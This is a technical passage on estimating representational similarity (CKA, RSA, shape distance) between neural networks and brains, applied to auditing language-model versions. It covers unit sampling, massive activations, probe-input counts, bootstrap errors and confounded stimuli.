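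Chun and colleagues accept the result but say that the interpretation holds only when the true CKA is zero. The shrinkage formula supports them, because zero divided by any factor is still zero. A test on unrelated data therefore can't detect this shrinkage. For the identical networks with γ = 300, 200 units and 200 inputs, Chun and colleagues' formulas give about 0.62 for plain CKA and 0.40 for debiased CKA. Debiasing moves the score further from the true value of 1 because it removes an upward error that was partly offsetting a downward one.

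The objection doesn't affect most of Murphy and colleagues' findings. Shrinkage cannot turn a zero into a positive score, so their evidence that correctly paired fMRI data carried a real signal still holds. It also shouldn't change which network layer best matches a given brain area, because the area's scores shrink by the same factor for every layer. Comparisons between brain areas are less safe. If the voxels count as a sample from a larger population and both areas have γ = 50, the measured score would be 83% of the true score for an area with 110 voxels and 98% for one with 1,000.

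### Which directions a few units can resolve

Kang, Canatar and Chung explain the same loss through eigenvectors in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. Each eigenvector of a network's Gram matrix is a pattern across the probe inputs. CKA is a weighted sum of the squared overlaps between the two networks' eigenvectors, with more weight on eigenvectors that have larger eigenvalues.

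When the auditor reads few units, the estimated eigenvectors deviate from the true ones and mix with each other, which Kang and colleagues call delocalization. In the simplest case, with one strong direction over an even background, the estimated direction contains almost no information about the true one until the true direction's strength exceeds a critical value that depends on n/q, after which the two roughly align.

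Real networks have many directions of decreasing strength. Kang and colleagues model these with a power law, in which the eigenvalue of the i-th direction is proportional to i raised to a negative power. Under this model, only the leading directions stay close to their true positions. Adding units makes more directions recoverable, while adding inputs has little effect on the leading ones.

With 200 inputs and eigenvalues proportional to i^−1.2, the rate in several of Kang and colleagues' simulations, a standard large-sample approximation for eigenvectors gives very different unit requirements for different directions. Keeping 90% of the squared overlap with the true eigenvector takes about 45 units for the first direction but more than 600 for the fifth, because later eigenvalues are closer together and their directions mix more easily. An audit with 200 units could therefore detect a change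 in the strongest direction but still be unreliable about the fifth.

Kang and colleagues also offer a way to recover the true similarity. It has three steps:

1. Fit a power law to the observed eigenvalues to estimate the true ones.
2. Calculate how far the estimated eigenvectors should have drifted, which depends only on the true eigenvalues, n and q.
3. Search for true overlaps between the two networks, each between 0 and 1, that would produce the observed overlaps after that much drift.

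The method can recover only the leading overlaps, but these contribute most to CKA. In a simulation with identical populations, it estimated a similarity close to 1 from about 20 neurons. Kang and colleagues then applied it to recordings from V2, another early visual area, comparing 20 of 103 neurons with 32 vision models. The estimates were consistently higher than the raw scores, as expected. Any upward correction would have produced this result, so it is weaker evidence than the split-electrode test on monkeys.

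The method assumes that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law. The simulation was built to satisfy this assumption, but a network with one or two dominant directions would violate it. Kang and colleagues suggest extending the method with more flexible curves. Doubly corrected CKA needs no assumption about the eigenvalues, so it seems the better choice for an auditor who only wants a score. The eigenvector method can also indicate which directions the score depends on.

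Kang and colleagues warn that reading few neurons can reverse a ranking of models. In their example, one model matched the brain on its first three directions, while another was the better match overall but matched on the next three. With 30 neurons, the first model wrongly scored higher. The score was a form of canonical correlation analysis that weights the top ten directions equally. CKA should not reverse a ranking in this way on average if the auditor reads every unit in both models, because the shrinkage formula lowers both scores by the same proportion.

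### When an auditor can read the whole layer

The loss disappears when an auditor reads all d units of a layer, because the layer is then the whole population of interest and each unit's match with itself belongs in the similarity score. Chun and colleagues used every unit of a layer in their test on Llama 3. Correcting for units alone did no better than no correction, and correcting for inputs alone did as well as correcting for both.

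The shrinkage formula doesn't reach zero loss at q = d because it assumes an unlimited population. The counting argument extends to a layer of known width. If the auditor picks q of its d units at random without repeats, each model's factor becomes

1 + ((γ − 1)/q) × ((d − q)/(d − 1))

where γ is the effective dimension of the full layer. Neither of Chun and colleagues' papers states this formula, although their dimensionality paper gives estimators for a matrix of known finite size.

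The table shows the average similarity score between two identical copies of a layer when the auditor picks units separately for each copy, using the largest Pythia model, which has 4,096 units per layer and γ of about 199.

| Units read from each copy | Score, unlimited population | Score, layer of 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 512 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 2,048 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
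| 4,096 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The auditor would have to read about 1,960 units, nearly half the layer, to keep the loss under 5%. Reading the whole layer is simpler, and storage is rarely a good reason to avoid it. Ten thousand activation patterns from each of 80 layers with 8,192 units would take about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

An auditor who has read every unit in a layer should use debiased CKA. The doubly corrected version would instead estimate the score for a hypothetical layer with infinitely many units. For two unrelated models with 4,096 units and an effective dimension of 300, it would raise a score of 0.69 to about 0.74, and the auditor could mistake the increase for extra evidence that the models are related.

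Partial access is harder to avoid. A developer may release only some of the activations, or an old audit may have saved only a sample of units. The auditor should then correct for units and report q and d along with the score.

### Two versions read at the same units

An auditor who compares two versions of a model will probably read the same unit positions in both. Units in the same position, such as unit 7 in each version, may be almost identical. These matches enlarge the numerator too, so the shrinkage formula no longer applies.

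Chun and colleagues encountered the same problem when they compared repeated recordings from the same electrodes, using 30 presentations of 100 images. Debiased CKA was biased in both its numerator and its denominator, so their estimator drops the matched-unit terms from the numerator as well.

The counting argument shows what happens to an uncorrected score. Let s be the true score and t the average squared correlation between a unit's activity in the old version and its activity in the new one. If all units vary by about the same amount and both versions have effective dimension γ, the debiased score is approximately

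(γt + (q − 1)s) / (γ + q − 1)

This is a weighted average of the true score and the stability of individual units. With γ = 300 and q = 200, stability gets 60% of the weight. The formula is another extension of the argument rather than a published result.

Two identical versions have s = t = 1, so they score 1 however few units the auditor reads. But reading few units can hide a change when the versions differ. Suppose an update adds one new direction of activity, spread across all the units of a very wide layer, and this raises each unit's variance by 2%. Each unit's activity stays much the same, with t = 0.98. But the new direction is strong compared with the 300 existing ones, so the true CKA is about 0.945. Reading the same 200 units in both versions gives about 0.966, which misses more than a third of the drop.

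Reading different units in the two versions would avoid matched units, but identical versions would then score only 0.40. An auditor who must use a shared sample should remove the matched-unit terms from both the numerator and the denominator.

### A few very large units

All these formulas treat units as interchangeable, but in language models some units have far larger activations than the rest. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes a handful of coordinates, known as massive activations, with 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude. Their positions are fixed in each model, for instance 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in a Llama model.

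Changing the architecture may not get rid of massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), researchers gave models of 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and a massive activation formed inside that channel.

A large value affects CKA only if it varies from input to input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) summarises earlier findings that massive activations are nearly constant and occur mainly on the first token or on delimiters. If an auditor reads every prompt at a position where the massive value is present, centring removes most of it. If only some of the prompts have it at the position read, it varies across inputs and can distort CKA.

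Suppose one unit in a layer of 4,096 jumps to 1,000 times the standard deviation of an ordinary unit on 1% of prompts and stays near zero on the others. Its variance is then about 9,900 times that of an ordinary unit. If the ordinary units alone have an effective dimension of 300, the whole layer has an effective dimension of about 2. The large unit accounts for 99.9% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

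Suppose an update leaves this unit unchanged but changes the others so much that they would score 0.5 on their own. The full layer would still score 0.9997. An auditor who picks 1,000 units at random has a 24% chance of including the large one. The score will be close to 1 if the sample includes it and much lower if it doesn't, so the average score over many samples would match neither outcome.

Chun and colleagues' more general formula shows how the assumption fails. It replaces γ − 1 with γ/ψ − 1, where ψ is the effective fraction of units with large responses:

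ψ = (average unit variance)² / average of the squared unit variances

If all units vary equally, ψ is 1. In the example it is about 0.0005, so the layer behaves as if it had only two units. An auditor who can read the layer once can compute ψ before deciding whether sampling is safe. If q × ψ is only a few units, picking units at random is not safe, whatever the effective dimension is.

Measurements on real models suggest that the single power law assumed by Kang and colleagues' recovery method fails badly in some models and much less in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30–40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In models with large activations in their middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance at those depths, while models without them needed hundreds of components. A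 single power law would fit the models with large activations poorly.

Avoiding the first token and delimiters doesn't remove every unit with large values. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes last-layer units that take extreme values on most inputs, and traces them to a tendency to predict common words.

Another option is to leave out the largest units. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) ranked units by their variance on unaltered text and removed the top five before computing CKA. This lets the other units affect the score, but it hides changes in the removed units, which may matter to the model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* clamped the three largest units and found that prediction errors increased in every model tested, though it used only eight sequences. It seems best to report one score with the largest units and one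 without them, excluding the same units from both versions being compared.

### Random mixtures instead of picked units

An auditor who has to reduce the data can also use random projection, which replaces the d original units with q new values for each input. Each new value is a sum of all d units with random weights, so no large unit can be left out by chance. Chun and colleagues note that ψ equals 1 under this kind of sampling when the effective dimension is large.

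Kang and colleagues' theory also models the recorded neurons as random mixtures. In their experiments, they projected the data when they had more neurons than they wanted to analyse. Electrodes record particular neurons rather than mixtures, so the theory may describe a projected layer more accurately than a real recording with a few dominant neurons.

In the example with one very large unit, 200 random mixtures would reproduce the full layer's score to within about 1%, while picking 200 units at random would miss the large one 95% of the time. But the large unit keeps the full layer's score close to 1 even though all the other units changed, and the mixtures would reproduce that flaw. The auditor would have to remove or rescale the large unit before mixing.

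Projection has no advantage when the units are similar in size. With an effective dimension of 300, independent sets of 200 mixtures from two identical networks would score about 0.40. Ordinary random mixtures also lose accuracy when q = d, because their random weights partly duplicate one another. The auditor can avoid this by applying a random rotation to the full layer and keeping q of the new coordinates, so that the loss falls to zero as q approaches d. Using the same rotation for both versions of a model creates the same problem as reading the same units, and needs the same correction in the numerator.

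Mixtures are most useful when a developer controls access. A developer who chooses which units to release could leave out those that changed most. The auditor can prevent this by supplying the random weights after the developer has committed to a model. The developer can then return mixtures of the whole layer without handing over the original activations, though the auditor still has to trust that the developer computed them correctly.

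## How many probe inputs make the error bar narrow enough

When an auditor reads every unit in a layer, the main remaining source of error is the choice of probe inputs, since a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many sets of prompts of the same size. If a score has little bias, the true value lies within two standard errors of it about 95% of the time.

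Fifty inputs can show that two language models are related, but distinguishing a score of 0.95 from one of 0.97 takes far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs a standard error of about 0.007, which is the gap divided by 2.8. If 200 inputs gave a standard error of 0.02, the auditor would need about 1,570 inputs.

### Why beating chance takes fewer inputs

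Debiased CKA measures how similarly two networks represent each input's relation to all the others. When the networks are related, some inputs contribute more to this similarity than others. The score then behaves like an average of n separate contributions, one per probe input, so its error falls as 1/√n.

Random pairing removes these contributions because each input's agreement with the rest averages to zero. Only the noise in individual pairs of inputs remains, and since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the spread falls as 1/n. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) gives both rates for the unbiased estimate of HSIC, the numerator of CKA. *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence* (2026) describes the same cancellation in several other measures of dependence.

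Quadrupling the number of probe inputs cuts the spread of chance scores to a quarter, but only halves the error in the similarity score of two related networks.

### Worst-case bounds on shape distance

In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) asked how many inputs are needed to estimate shape distance, a different similarity measure. Shape distance is the distance that remains after rotating one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible. With few inputs and many units, the rotation can fit accidental patterns, so unrelated networks look too similar.

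Pospisil and colleagues' upper bound on the error is proportional to d/√n, where d is the number of units and n is the number of inputs, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Doubling the units could therefore require four times as many inputs. They also constructed a case in which the error is proportional to √(d/n), so doubling the units requires only twice as many inputs. The worst case lies somewhere between the two. Both the bound and the error in the constructed case shrink as 1/√n, so no sharper analysis could improve that rate for this estimator.

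The bounds are too loose to set a sample size for a language model. For a layer with 4,096 units, scaled so that the mean square of any activity pattern is at most 1, the squared distance per unit can't exceed 2. Reducing its error to 0.1 would take about 1.2 million inputs in the constructed case and 60 billion under the upper bound. *Estimating shape distances on neural representations with limited samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), a two-page version of the work, suggests using the bounds to plan experiments. But the longer paper leaves them out of its plots of confidence intervals because, with small samples, the bounds were wider than the whole range from 0 to 1.

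Pospisil and colleagues also developed an estimator with less bias. Shape distance depends on the singular values of the matrix of covariances between the two networks' units. The estimator approximates the sum of these values from quantities that a small sample can estimate without bias. The user sets a limit on the remaining bias, and a lower limit makes the estimate more variable. In simulations, the estimator's 95% confidence intervals missed the true value only 2.3% of the time.

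They then applied the new estimator to recordings from the visual cortex of seven mice that had seen 2,800 images twice. They kept the 80 most reliable neurons in each recording and compared groups of 40 using 400 images. To create a true similarity of 0, they showed the two groups different images. The new estimator gave the right answer, while the standard one was too high. To create a true similarity of 1, they compared the same neurons on repeated presentations of the same images. In this test, the new estimator was more biased than the standard one, and its intervals covered almost the entire range.

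With 400 images, the bias-corrected estimate for two different groups of neurons responding to the same images was around 0.5, with an interval from 0 to 1. The sample was therefore uninformative even after the correction, and publishing the 0.5 without its interval would have hidden this. Using all 2,800 images narrowed the interval to roughly 0.25–0.75.

Xiong and colleagues obtained a more encouraging bound for the unnormalised relative of CKA. They define a squared distance D² between two networks' centred Gram matrices and prove that the variance of their estimate is at most proportional to

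D²ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/q_A + 1/q_B

The dimension of the input space doesn't appear in this rate, so varied inputs such as natural images don't by themselves make the estimate converge more slowly. When an auditor samples both inputs and units, the bound implies that adding more of only one eventually stops improving the estimate. Xiong and colleagues recommend using about equal numbers of each. An auditor who has recorded every unit in the layer only needs to add inputs.

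The paper does not try to find the sharpest constant in the bound, and recommends estimating the variance from the data instead. Doing so matters even more for CKA, because its variance changed with the number of inputs and neurons in very different ways across the paper's experimental settings.

### Error bars in representational similarity analysis

Schütt and colleagues estimate the standard error of an RSA score with a bootstrap. They randomly draw the same number of stimuli from the experiment's set, with replacement, and recompute the score from the matching rows and columns of both distance tables. The spread of scores over many such draws approximates the spread over new experiments. Some stimuli are drawn more than once, and the distance between two copies is zero in both tables. Schütt and colleagues leave out these pairs because every model would predict them correctly and score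 too high.

Neuroscientists usually want a result to hold for new people or animals as well, so they resample subjects and stimuli together. Schütt and colleagues found that this counts the measurement noise three times, making the error bars too wide. Resampling only subjects counts it once, as does resampling only stimuli. This suggests a correction:

corrected variance ≈ 2 × (variance from subjects + variance from stimuli) − variance from both together

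Ignoring the choice of stimuli is much more dangerous. In one simulation, two models performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli but were compared on a smaller random selection. Tests that resampled only subjects falsely showed one model to be better in up to 60% of cases instead of the intended 5%, and the problem grew as subjects were added. An auditor who compared many training runs on one fixed set of prompts would make the same mistake, because more runs would make the result look firmer without showing that it holds for other prompts.

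Schütt and colleagues add cross-validation when a model has adjustable parameters. They fit the parameters on some stimuli and subjects and compute the score on the others, repeating this within each bootstrap draw. A simple audit has no parameters to fit, but an auditor who searches for the layer or weighting that gives the highest score should choose it on one set of prompts and report the score from another.

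The researchers tested the method on simulated brain scans generated from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and on resampled recordings from humans and mice. In the AlexNet simulations, the estimated standard errors were accurate with at least about 40 stimuli and 20 subjects. They were too large with fewer stimuli and too small with very few subjects. The ability to tell models apart kept growing as a power law of the number of stimuli. Adding stimuli helped more than adding subjects in this simulation because scores varied more between stimuli than between subjects.

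Forty stimuli made the error bar accurate, but not necessarily narrow. The models in these tests were different layers of a network or different brain areas, and two versions of a language model may be much more similar to each other than those were.

### Noise that a language model lacks

Part of the error in brain recordings comes from the measurement itself. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and this noise makes every pair of patterns look further apart. If q neurons each have independent noise with variance σ², the measured squared distance between two patterns is too large by 2qσ² on average. With 100 neurons and a noise variance of 1, two stimuli with identical true patterns would have a measured squared distance of 200 on average.

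Noise may also distort the distances unevenly. If some stimuli have noisier measurements than others, or if the noise in two measurements is correlated, the distance table partly reflects the design of the experiment. Schütt and colleagues cite Walther and colleagues (2016) and Cai and colleagues (2019) on this bias.

Cross-validated distances avoid the bias by using two independent measurements of each pattern. The researcher subtracts pattern b from pattern a in each measurement and takes the dot product of the two difference vectors:

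cross-validated distance = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

The noise in the two measurements is unrelated, so it averages out. The result averages zero for identical patterns and can be negative. Cai and colleagues instead proposed a Bayesian method, which may be more stable but requires more detailed assumptions about how measurements depend on each other.

A language model's forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into activations, has almost none of this noise. With fixed weights and random features such as dropout switched off, the same text gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences, so an auditor doesn't need cross-validated distances. The auditor can ignore the rounding if two runs of the same model, with the prompts in different batches, have a similarity score that is below 1 by much less than the target standard error.

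The measurements become random again if each model generates its own response before the auditor records its activity. Feeding both models the same fixed text avoids this. The remaining uncertainty comes from which prompts the auditor chose, and repeating those prompts can't reduce it.

### Planning from a pilot

Since no published bound gives a usable number, the auditor has to measure the error on a small sample and scale it up:

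1. Draw n₀ prompts independently from the inputs of interest, run them through both models and read every unit.
2. Compute debiased CKA on many random subsets of increasing size, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200 prompts. The average should stay about the same as the subsets grow.
3. Estimate the standard error SE₀ of the full pilot by resampling whole prompts.
4. Calculate the number of prompts for the target standard error:

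n = n₀ × (SE₀ / target)²

The second step reveals bias, which an error bar around the score would not show. Williams and colleagues computed one kind of shape distance between image-recognition networks and found that it was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole test set. A distance that accounted for the layout of the images leveled off with fewer images. If debiased CKA also keeps changing as inputs are added, the auditor should look for the cause before relying on the formula.

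For the third step, the auditor can score many random halves of the pilot. The standard deviation of these scores is approximately the standard error of the full pilot. A half-sized sample has twice the variance of the full pilot, but the halves share the pilot's error, which halves the variance between their scores. The subsets in the second step can't replace this calculation, because larger subsets overlap more and their spread shrinks to zero at all 200 prompts, regardless of the true error.

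Suppose a pilot of 200 prompts gives a standard error of 0.02. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

| Target standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | ± 0.04 | 200 |
| 0.01 | ± 0.02 | 800 |
| 0.005 | ± 0.01 | 3,200 |
| 0.001 | ± 0.002 | 80,000 |

The pilot's standard error is an estimate, and the required number of prompts grows with its square. If the true value were 0.024 instead of 0.02, a target of 0.005 would require about 4,600 prompts rather than 3,200. The auditor should add a margin to the prompt count and estimate the standard error again after the main run.

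Rare prompts with extreme activations are a bigger risk. If 1% of prompts produce a very large activation in some unit, a pilot of 200 prompts has a 13% chance of including none of them, and its standard error could then be far too small.

### Tokens from one prompt are not separate inputs

Two hundred prompts of 50 tokens each can give a 10,000-row activation matrix per layer, with one row per token. But the error formulas assume independent inputs, and tokens from one prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context.

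Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household. If each prompt supplies m tokens, and r is the correlation between the contributions of two tokens from the same prompt, the variance is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With m = 50 and r = 0.2, this factor is 10.8, so the 10,000 tokens are worth about 930 independent ones. An auditor who resampled individual tokens would get an error bar 3.3 times too narrow. With unlimited tokens per prompt, the 200 prompts would still be worth at most 1,000 independent tokens. The value of r here is only an example, and an auditor would need to estimate it for each layer.

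Tokens from the same prompt can also raise the score, as groups of paraphrases do. In this example, pairs of tokens from the same prompt make up about 0.5% of all pairs of different rows, the same share as self-comparisons among 200 inputs. If tokens within a prompt have very similar activations, the score would regain much of the chance similarity that plain CKA has at 200 inputs.

The simplest solution is to take one activation pattern from each prompt. An auditor who needs several patterns per prompt should resample whole prompts and drop every comparison between tokens from the same prompt.

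### Copies in a bootstrap sample

Resampling with replacement creates a related problem for debiased CKA. In a bootstrap sample of n prompts, any two positions have a 1 in n chance of holding the same prompt. Debiasing doesn't correct for these copies, just as it doesn't correct for paraphrases.

The diagonal also makes up 1/n of the Gram matrix, so the copies add back almost exactly what debiasing removed. On average, debiased CKA on the bootstrap samples is close to plain CKA on the original sample. For the unrelated language models that Tang and colleagues compared, a bootstrap of the debiased scores would be centred near 0.72 instead of 0.65. The width of the bootstrap distribution would also be unreliable, partly because the number of copies varies between draws.

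Deleting only the copied pairs from the Gram matrices doesn't fix this, because the short formula for debiased CKA also uses combinations of three and four inputs. The auditor would have to remove every combination that contains the same prompt twice. Random halves avoid the problem because no prompt appears twice.

Another option is a formula that needs no resampling. Bounliphone, Gretton and colleagues (2014), in *A low variance consistent test of relative dependency*, calculate the standard error of HSIC from each input's contribution. Let aᵢ(K, L) be the average HSIC estimate over all sets of four inputs that include input i. An auditor can extend their method to debiased CKA by combining the contributions to its numerator and denominator:

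bᵢ = CKA × [aᵢ(K, L)/H(K, L) − aᵢ(K, K)/(2H(K, K)) − aᵢ(L, L)/(2H(L, L))]

standard error ≈ 4 × (standard deviation of bᵢ) / √n

The extension uses the standard approximation for the error of a ratio. It takes little compute, because the work grows only with n², and it also shows which prompts are responsible for most of the uncertainty. Like random halves, it is unreliable when the true score is close to 0, where the individual contributions vanish.

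### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Suppose a developer has two candidate updates and wants to know which stays closer to the old version. The auditor scores each candidate's similarity to the old version, using the same prompts for both. A prompt that lowers one score often lowers the other too, so most of the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other.

Bounliphone and colleagues prove this advantage for HSIC. The variance of the difference between two scores is

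variance of the first + variance of the second − 2 × their covariance

They compared using the same inputs for both scores with splitting the inputs into two halves, one for each score. Splitting removes the covariance but doubles both variances, and they prove that it always gives the less powerful test.

If both scores have a standard error of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard error of 0.009. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.028. Splitting the prompts between the two scores would give 0.04, and that design would need 20 times as many prompts to be as precise as using the same prompts for both.

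To get these savings, the auditor has to compute both scores on each random half and record their difference. Resampling the two versions separately would ignore the covariance and make the error bar about three times too wide in this example. With the formula above, the auditor subtracts the two values of bᵢ for each prompt before taking the standard deviation.

Checking whether two separate error bars overlap is also misleading. Scores of 0.95 and 0.97, each with a standard error of 0.02, have heavily overlapping intervals, but their paired difference of 0.02 is more than twice its standard error of 0.009.

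### Scores close to 1

The standard error shrinks as two versions become more alike. Expanding the CKA ratio around its true value s gives approximately

standard error ≈ κ(1 − s²) / √n

where κ depends on how unevenly the inputs contribute to the difference. This is a derivation from the definition of CKA rather than a published result. The standard error of an ordinary correlation has the same form.

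In the earlier example, an update adds one new direction of activity to a layer with an effective dimension of 300. If activity follows a bell curve in every direction, κ is between 1.3 and 1.4 for the scores below.

| True score | Standard error with 200 prompts | Prompts for an error of one tenth of the distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.017 | 590 |
| 0.95 | 0.009 | 690 |
| 0.97 | 0.006 | 730 |
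| 0.99 | 0.002 | 780 |

Estimating how far a similarity score is from 1, to within 10% of that distance, takes a similar number of prompts in every row. Telling 0.98 from 0.99 is therefore much easier than it would be if the standard error stayed fixed at 0.02, as in the pilot example.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how widely the change is spread across them. If the new direction were active on only 1% of prompts, with the same strength each time, κ would be about 10. At a true score of 0.99, the auditor would then need about 38,000 prompts instead of 780. A small pilot could easily miss the change and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

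Ordinary intervals can also extend past 1 when the score is close to it. A score of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.012 gives an interval of 0.956–1.004, although CKA can't exceed 1. Errors near this limit are lopsided, with more room below the score than above it. The auditor can use the transformation statisticians use for correlations, z = ½ ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)), where s is the estimated score. The standard error of z is the original standard error divided by 1 − s². Calculating the interval for z and converting it back gives 0.936–0.994.

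Even this method fails when two versions are almost identical. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the distance between two networks is at or near zero, because the contributions of individual inputs also vanish. If two versions give exactly the same activations on every prompt, every subset scores 1 and the estimated standard error is zero. The auditor should then use the number of prompts tested to limit how common differences could be. If all 3,200 independently drawn prompts give identical activations, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of prompts from the same source would reveal a difference.

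## Choosing probe inputs, token positions and preprocessing

Prompts from a different source might give a very different score, even when the error bar is narrow. The score also depends on the auditor's choice of tokens and method of rescaling activations, and running more prompts doesn't settle either choice.

Suppose an auditor draws prompts from five topics, and two models separate the topics in the same way but organise the prompts within each topic in unrelated ways. If differences between topics make up a fifth of the variation, spread evenly over four directions, and the rest is spread evenly over 300 directions, CKA is about 0.82 however many prompts the auditor runs. CKA squares the eigenvalues, which gives more weight to variation concentrated in a few directions. If the auditor subtracted each topic's average pattern first, debiased CKA would be about 0.

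### How dissimilar systems can score alike

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the choice of stimuli can mislead. In the mimic effect, two systems that respond to different features of the stimuli get a high RSA score. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

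Their first experiment compared two simple systems with known formulas. One measured the similarity of two points in a plane by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. The experiment used two datasets, each with two clusters of 50 points. In the first, the clusters lay in different directions from the origin, so points that were far apart were also at a wide angle, and the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. In the second, one cluster lay behind the other in the same direction, and the correlation was low.

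The second experiment used VGG-16, an image-recognition network. The researchers trained one copy on ordinary pictures from ten categories. They trained other copies on the same pictures with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These copies relied on the pixel, classifying pictures almost perfectly with it and near chance without it.

For one group of copies, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories inside the ordinary network. On pictures with the pixel, these copies scored about as high against the ordinary network as a second ordinary network would. Scores were much lower with other arrangements and on pictures without the pixel.

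The same method worked on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' activity as well as a network trained on natural photographs. The dataset had 3,200 images in eight categories. The main score compared average distances between categories, but the full table of images gave qualitatively similar results. The large sample didn't expose the confound because every image contained it.

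These arrangements were contrived, since the researchers needed to know the target's distances before placing the pixels. Their last experiment used only how the categories group. They placed pixels for animate things closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. On 92 images, networks trained with these pixels matched human brain activity as well as a network trained on natural images did. Random pixel positions gave a significantly lower score.

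The last experiment makes accidental mimicry plausible, because many features of natural images follow the same groupings. Dujmović and colleagues call the resulting error "not just possible but also probable", which goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge they can't tell whether such confounds explain any existing result.

Topic, language, length and formatting could confound an audit of language models. If one model detects harmful requests by their meaning and another by a few keywords, the pair may get a high similarity score on prompts where harm and keywords always occur together. To tell the models apart, the auditor would need harmless prompts that contain the keywords and harmful prompts that don't.

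### What defenders of RSA reply

The closest published reply is to a broader article by Bowers and colleagues, which criticised deep networks as models of human vision. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue against having to choose between natural-image benchmarks and controlled experiments. Their co-authors include Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the originators of RSA. They argue that controlled experiments answer specific questions but may miss what matters under realistic conditions. Large sets of natural images cover those conditions, but they concede that such sets "risk inconclusive results" because the sets aren't designed to separate competing explanations.

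Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, reply that few of their critics addressed confounds. They cite findings by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam that RSA scores between networks and the brain fell sharply for unfamiliar objects and after theoretically motivated changes to the images. These drops are evidence of the modulation effect in real data, without planted pixels.

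One philosophical defence of RSA holds that a representation consists of the relations between internal states. Two systems with the same distances between inputs would then represent those inputs in the same way, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the RSA score would still depend on the stimuli.

Both sides could accept that a high score correctly describes the activity on the tested inputs, but they disagree about what else follows from it. A random sample of ordinary traffic is the right set of prompts for an auditor who wants to know whether two versions organise that traffic alike, but testing whether they rely on the same features requires prompts in which those features vary independently. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) recommend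 more RSA studies that separate features in this way.

Resampling the stimuli, as Schütt and colleagues do, can't replace choosing them carefully. If a confound is present throughout the population of stimuli, it will also be present in every resample.

### When a few inputs decide the score

A handful of inputs can also determine the score. In large image classifiers, long runs of neighbouring layers had almost identical CKA scores. In 2022, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith traced this pattern to a small group of images that shared a property, such as a similar background colour, and produced very strong activity along one direction. The dominant images could differ between training runs of the same architecture.

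Davari and colleagues explained this sensitivity mathematically in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). They took one set of activations, moved a subset of the inputs a long way in one direction, and compared the result with the original. As the distance grows, plain CKA approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / average squared length of a pattern) × √γ̂

where ρ is the share of inputs moved, m is their average pattern before the move, and γ̂ is the sample effective dimension. The lengths refer to centred patterns. The move can leave groups of inputs just as easy for a linear classifier to separate, so the score may collapse although the network works as well as before.

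The table applies the same reasoning to 200 prompts and a true effective dimension of 50. Each outlying prompt moves in a new direction by ten times the length of a typical pattern. The values are calculated from the definition of CKA, not taken from published results.

| Two models compared | Plain CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for one outlying prompt | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Identical except for two prompts that move in the same direction | 0.19 | 0.20 |
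| Unrelated except for the same two outlying prompts | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Debiasing removes the effect of a single outlier in a direction the other prompts don't share, because the outlier changes only that prompt's similarity to itself. Two outliers in the same direction are also very similar to each other, and debiasing keeps that similarity. Such a pair can make nearly identical models look different or unrelated models look the same.

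Massive activations are a likely source of such inputs in language models, for instance when only a few prompts have a delimiter at the position the auditor reads.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that alignment scores can stay the same despite fundamental changes in a network's encoding manifold, which arranges units by how similarly they respond. Dropping influential inputs would not fix this problem.

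An auditor can check for influential inputs by computing each one's share of the squared off-diagonal entries in the centred Gram matrix:

wᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ² / ΣₖΣⱼ Kₖⱼ²

where the sums leave out every input's comparison with itself. The shares add up to 1, so the average for 200 prompts is 0.5%. In the second row of the table, each of the two outliers has a share of nearly half in the altered model. The check then has three steps:

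1. Compute the shares separately in both models.
2. Drop the 1% of prompts with the largest share in either model, then recompute debiased CKA. Repeat with 5%.
3. If the score moves by more than its standard error, report the scores with and without those prompts, and read the prompts.

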